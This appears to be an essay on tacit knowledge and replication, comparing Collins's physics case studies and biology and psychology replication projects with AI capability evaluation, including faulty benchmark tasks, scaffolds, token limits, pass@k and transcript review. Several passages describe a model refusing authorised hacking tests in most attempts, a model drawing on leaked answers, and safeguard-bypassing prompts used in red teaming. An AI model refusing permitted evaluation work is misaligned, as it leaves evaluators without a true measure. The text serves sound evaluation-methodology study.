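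*Uncognizable knowledge* is an ability people have without knowing how they do it, such as forming correct sentences in their native language. They can pass it on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Collins also calls it "uncognized" because science may one day explain some of these abilities. He found no example in the sapphire case, because the two groups already shared the general habits of experimental science. A new AI institute that hires most of its staff from outside the field could share fewer habits with experienced testers.

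### How hard is it supposed to be?

Difficult procedures often become routine, and Collins describes four ways this happens. When people work together, they learn things that were never obvious from the papers, which passes on most concealed, mismatched and ostensive knowledge. As the science improves, experts learn why a trick works and can then explain it to strangers. A skill can also spread from person to person until most of a field has it, even though nobody can put it into words. Finally, engineers can build the skill into a device that anyone can switch on, and Inspect does some of this for AI testing.

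A learner also needs some idea of how long to keep trying. The Glasgow physicists said they had mostly learned patience. They used to get the same Q several times in a morning and be tempted to accept it, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Repeated results can also mislead evaluators of AI models. Running a test ten times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't correct for a broken parser, which affects every run.

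Collins therefore proposed that scientists report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. His sample entry describes a group that needed 17 months and about 165 runs for its first success, and now needs about seven runs for each new sample. If a competent laboratory has a one in seven chance of success on each independent run, it will fail three times in a row about 63% of the time, so three failures are only weak evidence of a fault. It will fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so after 20 failures a newcomer should suspect a fault. A newcomer who didn't know the figure of seven couldn't judge whether a run of failures was normal.

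An AI institute could also report, in a few sentences, how many prompts and scaffolds its staff tried before they got the published score and how long this took. Collins admits that scientists may be reluctant to do this, because scientific papers are usually written to make the work look effortless, and a long list of failures looks like weakness.

### When nobody knows the right answer

It was easy to tell whether a TEA laser worked, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also studied the early search for gravitational waves, where there was no such sign. In the 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber built the first detectors and claimed to have found the waves, but other physicists disagreed. They couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were detectable waves, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins calls this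 the experimenter's regress.

Physicists eventually rejected Weber's claim, but Collins argues that failed repetitions weren't enough to settle it, and that physicists also had to agree that Weber had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that in new research people can choose between conflicting results only by judging the experimenters' competence.

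That conclusion seems too strong. Physicists can feed an artificial signal of known size into a detector and see whether it registers, and a reference model would give AI institutes a similar check. But the regress is still a problem for them when a test finds nothing. If a model captures the flag in a hacking test, and the answer hasn't leaked, it can do the task, whoever ran the test. If it fails, either the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. The obvious way to check the testers' skill is to see whether they get the right result, but nobody knows what the right result is.

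The regress also raises a problem for Collins's own case studies. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, points out that Collins assumes some people have a real skill that others lack when he writes about tacit knowledge, but treats success as something scientists have to agree on when he writes about the regress. Someone could therefore ask how he knows that Glasgow lacked skill in 1998, and not that Moscow was wrong. There is a good answer in the sapphire case, because it is hard to get a high Q by accident and the Glasgow group later got one without Russian help, but many AI tests have no evidence as reassuring as this.

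### How strong is the evidence?

The laser study is small. Even if all seven British laboratories had seriously tried with written sources alone and failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 35%, because at that rate seven independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. The laboratories weren't a random sample either. Collins acknowledges that he chose a new, experimental field, which was probably unusually good for showing his point.

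There was also no comparison group. Laboratories that needed help could often get it, so few had a reason to keep trying with only the papers. The laboratories also went on practising between visits. The papers were poor, and Collins thought the early ones were meant to establish who had been first and did little else. The study is good evidence that people don't learn to build lasers from bad papers, but much weaker evidence about what they could learn from a thorough manual.

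In the sapphire study, Checkhov could have posted some of what he brought to Glasgow. He supplied fine Chinese silk thread, which the group there used in place of steel piano wire. Collins also mentions that in July 1999, about a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire. If it had, a visit from Moscow was helpful but not essential. Collins accepts that people can reinvent a method or find a different one, but reinvention may be slow, and he doesn't say how long it took the Australians.

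More recent research suggests the problem isn't limited to physics. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and found that they were still negotiating what counted as the same experiment and the same result. The work also made them think harder about the role of skill and judgement in their field.

### Has anyone paid to write it down?

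In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that much supposedly tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has found it worthwhile to write down. In other cases, a group wrote its knowledge down long ago, and its members now know the text so well that they never open it, so they seem to outsiders to be working by instinct.

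If it takes c hours to write a manual, and the manual saves b hours for each of n learners, it is worth writing when n × b is greater than c. An expert may do better to invite two learners to the laboratory, but should probably write a manual for 20. Britain's institute published its engineering playbook only after many other governments had set up their own institutes, which fits this account. The history of the laser fits too. A few years after the first papers, which gave little detail, a journal published a far more detailed article with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool.

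Better ways of recording things should also help. Steinmueller, in *Economics of knowledge codification*, argues that the boundary between tacit and codified knowledge moves as the technology for codifying knowledge improves. The Glasgow group would have learned more from a close-up video of a greased thread than from the words "pork fat", though they still couldn't have felt the thread.

Critics of this view say that a text is never enough by itself. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, rejects the neat division of knowledge into tacit and codified. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* discusses a related objection from Paul Duguid, that a codebook is useful only to someone who can interpret it. A second codebook could explain the first, but it would need interpreting too. This is true but settles little in practice,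 where what matters is how much a reader can't interpret. A physicist from Glasgow can already interpret most of what a physicist from Moscow writes.

Collins later conceded much of this, although he wasn't replying to the economists. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he replaced his five kinds of knowledge with three. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they tried, and it includes secrets and mismatched salience. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and he sees no way to make it explicit with current knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he accepts that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational, and that such knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason".

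He adds, however, that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". An experimenter can write down any one of the details that might matter, but not all of them, and often finds out which one a reader needed only when the reader fails. Even the very detailed article left a question for an American laboratory that set out to build a laser from it. The staff began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before the result was known.

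The economists are therefore probably right about most individual details, and Collins is right that nobody can list them all in advance. So a newcomer needs a way to ask questions of people who have already succeeded. This doesn't always require a visit. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on a poor piece of sapphire, and an email to Moscow revealed the problem.

A little suspicion is also sensible when experts say that nobody can write down what they do. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, looks at how people can exploit the blurred line between knowledge that is hard to express and knowledge that they would rather not share. A profession can protect its independence by calling its work a craft. An AI institute that says its red teaming is too subtle to document may be right, but other institutes should ask to see an attempt.

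### What shared code passes on

The parser that rejected correct answers in the GSM8K test is mostly a case of mismatched salience. The bug itself was just a mistake, but the written method left out the fact that the parser could make a large difference and needed checking. Nobody was hiding this, and it would have fitted into one sentence. The teams found the problem by comparing in detail what each had done, much as the Glasgow physicists learned about short threads.

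Sharing code would have prevented this error. Code also includes choices its author never thought about, so sharing it can pass on unrecognised knowledge. It helps much less with the other kinds.

| Kind of knowledge | Example in AI testing | Does shared code pass it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, which the testers consider too dangerous to publish | Only if they decide to include it |
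| Mismatched salience | How the parser treats "$42.00" when the answer is 42 | Yes |
| Ostensive | What a transcript looks like when a broken tool, not a lack of ability, is holding the model back | No, though transcripts with an expert's comments would help |
| Unrecognised | A default setting that raises scores without anyone having noticed | Yes, but the users don't learn that it matters |
| Uncognizable | A native speaker's sense of whether a reply in Kiswahili amounts to a refusal | No |

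Even when code works well, it lets people use a method without learning the reasons behind it. Someone who copied Checkhov's short thread without knowing the reason for it would have had no trouble until they needed to hang a much larger crystal. Similarly, an institute can run a good parser for a year without anyone there learning why it is good. A new model might then write "forty-two" instead of "42", and the parser would mark the answer wrong. The software would still produce a believable score, so the staff would read the transcripts only if they already suspected it.

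## How often are written protocols enough in other sciences?

Collins chose cases where he expected to find tacit knowledge, so they can't show how often written methods fail. The best count comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which tried between 2013 and 2020 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the authors.

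Even the better papers left out details such as catalogue numbers for the materials and how dense the cells should be at a key step. One of the worst omitted how many cells to inject into each mouse and how many days to wait before measuring the tumours. Anyone who had done the experiment could have supplied these details, so most of the gaps were tacit only in Collins's weakest sense, meaning that nobody had bothered to write the information down.

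When the team asked for help, the authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they didn't reply or gave no useful help. When asked for details, one group replied that "a standard procedure was used". Authors who were sent long lists of questions were only slightly less helpful than those sent short ones, so the amount of work involved doesn't explain much of the difference in helpfulness.

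### Running a protocol that experts have checked

The project then wrote full protocols and sent them out for peer review, inviting the original authors to take part. Reviewers approved protocols for 87 experiments, and laboratories started 76 of them. The replicators now had about as good a written method as anyone could reasonably ask for. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments needed changes once work began. The laboratories made all the necessary changes in 21 of those and none in 12. They finished 50 of the 76 experiments, at roughly $53,000 each.

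In one experiment, researchers injected mice with tumour cells that they had engineered to glow, so that they could follow the disease from outside the body. The cells glowed brightly before the injection, and the mice became ill, but the team couldn't detect any light from the mice. The team then picked out the brightest cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and got the experiment to work. Another experiment required evidence that at least 80% of the cells had taken up an added gene. The team never reached that threshold, even with new cells and suggestions from the original authors, and eventually gave up.

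Some of the 143 unfinished experiments were left unfinished for reasons other than poor instructions. The project dropped some workable ones to save money. In another case, the original authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made the DNA itself. The figure of 25 out of 76 is a better guide to how often a good protocol is enough, but it is also imperfect because some of the original methods may never have worked as described.

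### A year to find the stirring speed

In 2014 Hines and colleagues described in *Cell Reports* how two laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, got different results from the same protocol for breaking up breast tissue and sorting the cells by machine. According to the Scholarly Kitchen post *Reproducible Research* (2014), the laboratories had the same tissue and took a year to discover that they were stirring it at different speeds. A reader commented below the post that comparing the written protocols hadn't revealed the difference, and that the laboratories found it only by doing the experiment side by side. David Crotty, who wrote the post, thought the search took so long because people were more likely to suspect the complicated steps than one as basic as stirring.

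Once they knew the cause, they could have written the correction in half a sentence. As with the length of the lead in Collins's laser, the hard part was knowing that it needed to be written down. This is only one case, though, and people tell it because it is so striking.

In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five research centres measured how one line of breast cells responded to eight cancer drugs. Every centre received cells from the same stock, the same drugs and a detailed protocol. The centres scored growth on a scale where 1 means the drug has no effect, 0 means the cells have stopped multiplying, and a negative number means cells are dying. They then estimated the dose of each drug that would bring the score down to 0.5. At first, their estimates differed by up to 200-fold.

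One centre took a common shortcut and measured ATP, a molecule that cells use as fuel, when it should have counted live cells under a microscope. The maximum effects from the two methods differed by only 0.03 for the drug neratinib but by 0.61 for etoposide, on a scale only 2 units long, because a drug can change how much ATP a living cell contains. Testing neratinib alone would have made the shortcut look safe. Testers run a similar risk when they use judge models in a new language. At another centre, the image software was counting some dead cells as live ones, a fault much like the one in Singapore's parser.

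Niepel and colleagues tried to trace each odd result to its cause, but most didn't recur. So one centre varied the conditions of the procedure to see which ones mattered. Two years after the first measurements, a new technician there who had never done this kind of test got results that matched the earlier ones.

This is the best evidence here that careful work can turn a difficult procedure into one a beginner can follow. But the technician had training, and worked with the robots and colleagues of the centre that had studied the procedure most. The other centres improved a great deal, but their errors were still about twice as large. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making results reproducible adds about 20% to the cost of a large study, which a funder must be willing to pay.

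Laboratories that share a protocol don't always get the same results. *Application of human induced pluripotent stem cells for tissue modeling and therapy* describes a comparison in which several teams grew nerve cells from the same stem cells by the same protocol. Differences between the teams accounted for up to 60% of the variation in the results, and the causes included whether staff fed the cells at weekends. In *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, researchers agreed on protocols across laboratories, but for two of the insect species the effect of the treatment still depended on the laboratory. The paper also cites a study of drugs in mice in which a shared protocol did substantially reduce the differences between laboratories.

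### Does expert advice rescue a failed replication?

Psychologists have tested directly whether written protocols are enough. A 2015 project repeated 100 psychology studies and reproduced the effect in only 36 of the 97 that had originally found one. Critics replied that many of the repeats were badly designed. In 11 cases, the original researchers had raised concerns beforehand that the replicators hadn't resolved, and only one of those repeats succeeded. If bad design was the problem, fixing it should have helped these 11 studies most.

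In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) ran ten of the 11 in two versions, one with the 2015 protocol and one with a protocol they had revised to address the earlier concerns and comments from expert reviewers, who were often the original authors. Almost 14,000 people took part, at 59 sites. One of the studies was about how willing people are to make up after a conflict. The 2015 version used a story about an employee who takes two weeks off for a honeymoon. The revised version, which the team first tried out on students, used a story about a student whose roommate has found someone else to share the rent.

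The table gives the size of the effects as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.

| | Median effect (r) | Median number of participants | Significant, in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | .37 | 76 | 10 of 10 |
| 2015 replications | .11 | 85.5 | 1 of 10 |
| *Many Labs 5*, 2015 protocol | .04 | 562.5 | 0 of 10 |
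| *Many Labs 5*, revised protocol | .05 | 629.5 | 2 of 10 |

The square of r is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for, so the typical effect fell from about 14% to about 0.25%. Expert advice raised r by .002 or .014 on average, depending on the analysis, and the 95% confidence intervals reached no higher than .05. If the original effects had been accurate, about nine of the ten revised studies should have been significant. The revised version did significantly better than the 2015 version in the study about making up after a conflict and significantly worse in one other.

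Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise doesn't matter. The 2015 teams already knew how to run psychology experiments and had usually worked from the original materials, so the comparison is weak evidence about beginners. Some of the original effects may also not exist, in which case no amount of skill could reproduce them. A more important limit here is that the experts gave their advice in writing, as reviewers, so the study tested whether they could put the missing knowledge into a protocol. Someone who believes that the knowledge is tacit would have expected them to fail.

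Studies of replicators don't settle whether their skill affects the results. In *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (2020), Protzko and Schooler examined 100 attempts to repeat five psychology studies and found that researchers with stronger publication records did no better. But a publication record is a poor measure of skill at running an experiment. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* gives some evidence that skill may matter. In the 2015 project, the studies that the organisers had judged to need at least moderate expertise mostly gave results close to zero, while the easier ones showed a different pattern. That could mean that the replicators weren't skilled enough, or that difficult experiments produce more false findings.

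### "You lacked the skill"

Replications sometimes fail because the replicators weren't skilled enough. *The risk of the replication drive* argues that people repeating an experiment often don't have the time or money to become as good at it as the original researchers, who may have spent years on it. But anyone can explain away a failed replication like this, and if the explanation were always accepted, no failure could count against a result.

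Suppose a laboratory tries to replicate a published effect that has an even chance of being real. A skilled laboratory would detect a real effect 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20% of the time, and either would report an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. If the laboratory finds nothing, the chance that the effect is real drops from 50% to 17% if the laboratory is skilled, but only to 46% if it is unskilled. Readers can therefore learn very little from a failure unless they have other evidence of the laboratory's skill.

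In the cancer project, the team couldn't get all the original cell lines for one experiment and proposed similar ones. The reviewers didn't object until the results showed no significant effect, when they argued that the different cells explained it. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although it was the same as in the original. Errington and colleagues accept that the different cells might have mattered, but refused to call the result inconclusive based on a guess.

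In a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen's post, someone working on the cancer project called the appeal to "good hands" a terrible argument, because if a feature of a cell is real, several different methods should be able to detect it. The commenter also said the project's experiments used only basic techniques that people learn in their first year in a laboratory. It later turned out that two-thirds of the protocols the laboratories started needed changes. So the commenter was right to ask for independent evidence of skill, but underestimated how much could go wrong with basic techniques.

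One source of such evidence is a check with a known answer, run on the same equipment at about the same time as the real experiment. The rule that 80% of the cells had to take up the added gene partly served as such a check. When the team couldn't meet it, they reported that they hadn't tested the original claim, and didn't count the attempt as evidence against it. Researchers can also ask critics to list their objections before showing them the results, which was the purpose of peer review of the protocols. AI institutes could easily have the same dispute over a test that finds nothing, which is another reason to want reference models.

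### Machine learning

Machine learning is the field closest to AI testing, and its researchers, unlike biologists, can share the experiment itself as code. Before sharing code became common, readers often had only the paper. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code, and succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%).

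That is far better than none out of 193, but the two figures measure different things. The cancer team checked whether each paper was complete, while Raff, an experienced researcher, could fill a gap with a sensible guess, run the program and try again the same day. Asking authors still helped. Raff wrote to them about 50 papers, and succeeded with 85% of those whose authors replied and 4% of the rest. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to answer, so the replies probably don't explain the whole gap.

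Sharing code seems to make AI studies much easier to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies. They dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and at least partly reproduced half of the remaining 22. They succeeded with 86% of the studies that had shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that had shared data alone. Badly documented code was about as useful as well-documented code, whereas badly documented data often led to failure. The percentages are rough because they come from only 22 studies, but the result about documentation makes sense, since even undocumented code contains its settings.

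People made these attempts, and AI agents can now do some of the same work. A reproduced number can also be wrong, as the hacking task with the misnamed file showed.

### What makes a protocol sufficient?

Being able to copy the materials exactly helps most. A copied program is identical to the original, but laboratory materials can vary. The Scholarly Kitchen mentions laboratories that moved to a new university and couldn't repeat their own results because the local water was slightly different. It also helps if mistakes can be seen early, as when the mice failed to glow, and if trying again is quick. Raff could try again within hours, but in the cancer project the laboratory work for a paper took 90 weeks on average.

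Less obviously, someone needs to have found out which departures from the protocol matter. Niepel and colleagues had to vary the procedure on purpose to find out, and their first protocol, though detailed, hadn't been enough. Most researchers who publish a method have only shown that it worked once, in their own hands. Some steps may also be impossible to write down. In *What helps and hinders reproducible research?*, an engineer describes judging by experience how far to pull a material before releasing it.

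Running a public question-and-answer test on an open model meets most of these conditions, because the code and the model are both files and the test is easy to repeat. The main weakness is that a wrong score can look normal. Tests of agents are harder to copy if they depend on live websites or on a company's hosted model, because either can change without notice. Red teaming is harder still, because no protocol can list in advance what a tester should type after each reply.

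## How much does measuring a model's capabilities depend on the evaluator?

An institute testing how well a new model can hack must first decide which attackers it is worried about. A beginner would ask vague questions and give up early, while a well-funded group would build its own tools and try thousands of times. The AI Security Institute tries to fit each test to the attacker, and suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and a model. It has also found that a model can do well in one area of hacking and badly in another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

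Written rules can cover part of this step. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define the ability they are measuring, list what the test leaves out, and explain how the tasks relate to the definition. A new institute can do all of that from the start. But the rules don't specify which attacker to choose, so two institutes that follow them perfectly could build very different tests.

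### Do the tasks work?

Staff then write the tasks and a program that checks the answers. The best evidence of how often these are faulty comes from coding tests, because many of them are public. In one of these, SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix a bug described in a real report from an open-source program, and its fix is run through checks it can't see. To create the test, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

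For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers rechecked each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. For example, one task was to change a program that draws diagrams, but the hidden tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned.

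That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set even if the other 362 have no faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation's page documenting its own version of the test, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the test's 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed other broken tasks.

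Faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, but only 66–73% of the tasks were sound by OpenAI's two counts, so at least 8–14 percentage points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Some checks let incomplete fixes pass, and a model may also have seen the answers in training. On the older test, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's release notes that the task hadn't given.

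An institute can publish its tasks, solutions and checks, apart from any it withholds for security, and OpenAI's list of common faults would help anyone writing new ones. But evaluators have to judge whether a vague instruction is unfair or merely realistic, and OpenAI's two groups of reviewers didn't always agree.

### How much does the scaffold matter?

Evaluators can share a scaffold as code, which preserves small decisions that a written description might omit. For instance, Epoch AI uses its prompt to instruct the model not to change the existing checks. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and then fail because the checks still use the old name.

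Estimates of the scaffold's effect vary. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. Scores improved significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits in February 2026, so results from the same organisation could depend on when it ran the test.

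But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for the specialised scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their own models. METR's general-purpose ones did about as well with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found fairly small differences in success, of 0–8 percentage points for the same model, and all but the largest could have been chance. The bigger difference was in cost. Some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and evaluators use tokens to measure how much a model reads and writes.)

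The Network's third joint exercise is consistent with this. Seah and colleagues found that removing the tool for running Python code had no clear effect on success, but on the easier set of hacking tasks it increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. A competent general scaffold therefore seems good enough for many purposes, as long as the model has tokens to spare. Under a tight token limit, a model with an inefficient scaffold would fail some tasks it could otherwise complete.

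How an evaluator connects to a model can affect the results as much as the scaffold does. Epoch AI found that the reasoning-effort setting never reached one company's hosted version of an open model, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. The developer Minimax reported that its model's score on a test with simulated users differed by 23 points depending on whether evaluators used the company's own interface or a standard one.

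### How long should the model be allowed to work?

With the scaffold in place, staff try to bring out the model's full ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. One of the simplest methods is to let the model work for longer.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on coding, mathematics, medicine and general academic questions. Each model attempted each task ten times with the same scaffold, and in five of those runs it was told whether its answers were right. The token limit per run was between 5 million and 30 million, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Scores in mathematics, on academic questions and on one of the two coding tests kept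 rising well beyond the usual limits, but scores in medicine levelled off early.

The evaluator's choice of token limit has a large effect on measured hacking ability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure involves some guesswork, because the longest task in the institute's set takes a person about 12 hours. But around 8% of the tasks were solved only in attempts that used at least 10 million tokens.

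So one institute could tell its minister that a model can do two hours of an expert's work, and another could say fourteen hours, without either being wrong. The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

In the Network's exercise, by contrast, raising the token limit made almost no difference, and both models' gains levelled off before 1 million tokens. Those models were weaker, and UK AISI finds that newer ones make better use of extra tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens, which was more than enough for the models in that exercise, was far too low for the best models a year later.

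Evaluators also choose whether to tell the model if it was right, and this choice is easy to leave out of a report. In McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of run, this feedback helped most on the academic questions and on SWE-Bench Pro. The feedback is realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually knows when they have got in, but less realistic for someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer.

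All these figures come from teams that changed a setting on purpose. They show how much a different setting can change a score, but not how often an inexperienced team would choose a poor one, which nobody seems to have measured.

### One model, three different scores

The number of attempts can matter even more than the number of tokens. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

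1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in ten independent attempts and 99% in a hundred. Evaluators call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. One team could report the model's average success rate of 5% while another reports its pass@100 of 99%. Both would be right, but a reader who saw only "success rate" might think that they had tested different models.

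A reader also cannot convert one score into the other afterwards. For example, two models could each average 5% on a set of 100 tasks, even though one has a 5% chance of solving each task and the other always solves the same five and never solves the rest.

| | Average success rate | Expected pass@10 | Expected pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Always solves five tasks, never the others | 5% | 5% | 5% |

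A reader needs the results for each task to tell these models apart. Real models fall in between. In the Network's exercise, the two models solved 39 and 45 of the 79 easier tasks, respectively, in only some of their ten attempts.

Two careful institutes can also disagree by chance alone. If each makes ten attempts at a task that the model solves 5% of the time, there is a 48% chance that one of them will see a success and the other won't. They could then reach opposite conclusions about whether the model "can" do the task, even if they ran identical code. As with Collins's seven laser laboratories, a run of failures proves little. An institute that sees ten failures in a row can't rule out a success rate as high as 26%.

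The Network's guide tells evaluators to report how they combined the attempts and to choose a method that suits their purpose. Reporting the method is easy, but choosing one depends on the attacker. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so pass@100 may be the right measure. If a failed attempt would set off an alarm, the chance of succeeding on the first attempt matters more.

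### Which failures are real?

Hacking tests are easy to score by program, but the Network warns that this convenience can lead evaluators to test abilities that a program can score instead of the ones they care about. Automatic scoring also doesn't show why a model failed. Someone has to read the transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did, to find out whether the model lacked the ability or something else stopped it.

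In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff reviewed 6,390 attempts at the institute's own hacking tasks (nine models, 71 tasks, ten attempts per model at each task). They first read a sample of failures from ten of the tasks and noticed that one model, labelled B4, kept refusing to take part. They then checked the rest by computer. About 30% of B4's attempts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in those attempts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed this apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

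The scoring program had counted all these attempts as failures to hack. Staff discovered how common the refusals were when they looked into the length of the transcripts. They concluded that they couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. They also found that two models from another developer had hardly used their reasoning mode, although staff had set it to "high".

The study calls a failure "spurious" if slightly more effort at elicitation would make it disappear. It didn't test which failures were spurious, so it gives no overall figure for how far too low the scores were.

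Evaluators are now writing down how to read these logs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method that draws on work at the British and American institutes, METR and elsewhere. A newcomer could immediately follow its advice to read attempts that came close to a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easy one.

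Their worked example also shows the limits of a list. A model had done worse than expected on a public hacking test, so the team read some of its failures and found refusals. They searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few cases but missed others because models word their refusals differently, especially from one generation to the next. An institute that had never tested a similar model would have had less reason to expect a higher score, and so less reason to look.

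### What does the score mean?

Finally, someone has to turn the score into a statement about risk. If the score was still rising when the model ran out of tokens, they should report it as a minimum. It is harder to decide how much higher the model's true ability might be, and whether the difference would matter.

Even experienced evaluators rely partly on the developer when measuring a model's capabilities. METR based its conclusion that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk partly on its own tests and partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation, training and the model's expected abilities. The AI Security Institute wants its regular talks with developers to cover elicitation and the developers' internal results, which it can compare with its own. An institute that ran the same code without such talks could get the same score, but would be less able to judge whether it was accurate.

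### Can written guidance keep up?

Evaluators are arguably turning this skill into written methods quickly. METR (2024) published an example protocol that included advice on elicitation. The British institute's elicitation protocol followed in 2025. Staff who follow its checklist set a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record what didn't work, which is close to what Collins wanted from physicists.

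More methods and tools have appeared since. UK AISI's *Evaluation Checklist* requires anyone who contributes a new test to the institute's public collection to include a report on the test's validity, and recommends using AI agents for some of the work. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a standard way to register a plan before testing and report the results afterwards. In autumn 2026, UK AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

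Some of the evaluator's skills may also matter less than they once did. Apollo Research once called evaluation "much more an art than a science", citing a finding that small changes in prompt formatting could move a model's score by up to 76 points. When Epoch AI recently tried different prompts and temperatures with an open OpenAI model on 198 difficult science questions, the scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and questions differed, but they suggest that better models can make a skill unnecessary before evaluators have documented it.

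One objection is that each new model makes some of the published guidance obsolete. The British protocol itself calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It leaves the more intuitive parts to "evolving norms" within the institute. The plans the institute writes before a model arrives leave out the final prompts, tool set-up and settings, because staff can only find these by experimenting with the model.

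Tests also become outdated. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation within months. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its main hacking set, even with the old limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the set could no longer measure the limit of their abilities. Institutes also often want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when hosting faults are more likely. Epoch AI found that hosting companies ran a recently released model noticeably worse than an established one.

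This reply is right about settings and particular tests, but much less right about methods. Evaluators still need to keep the final questions separate from the ones they use for tuning, and to read the failures, as they did in 2024. Guidance lasts longest when it explains how to find the right setting for a new model. UK AISI is working on one such rule, which is to keep raising the token limit until the model stops solving harder tasks. A newcomer could follow that rule without help, but would need a lot of computing power. Running 71 hacking tasks five times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use nearly 18 billion tokens on one model.

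## How much does red teaming depend on the tester?

A program can score a hacking test by checking whether the model found the flag, a hidden piece of text, but red teaming often has no equivalent check. The tester has to get an answer out of a model trained to refuse, judge whether the answer is dangerous, and work out who would be harmed if somebody acted on it. These tasks take different skills, and few people have all of them.

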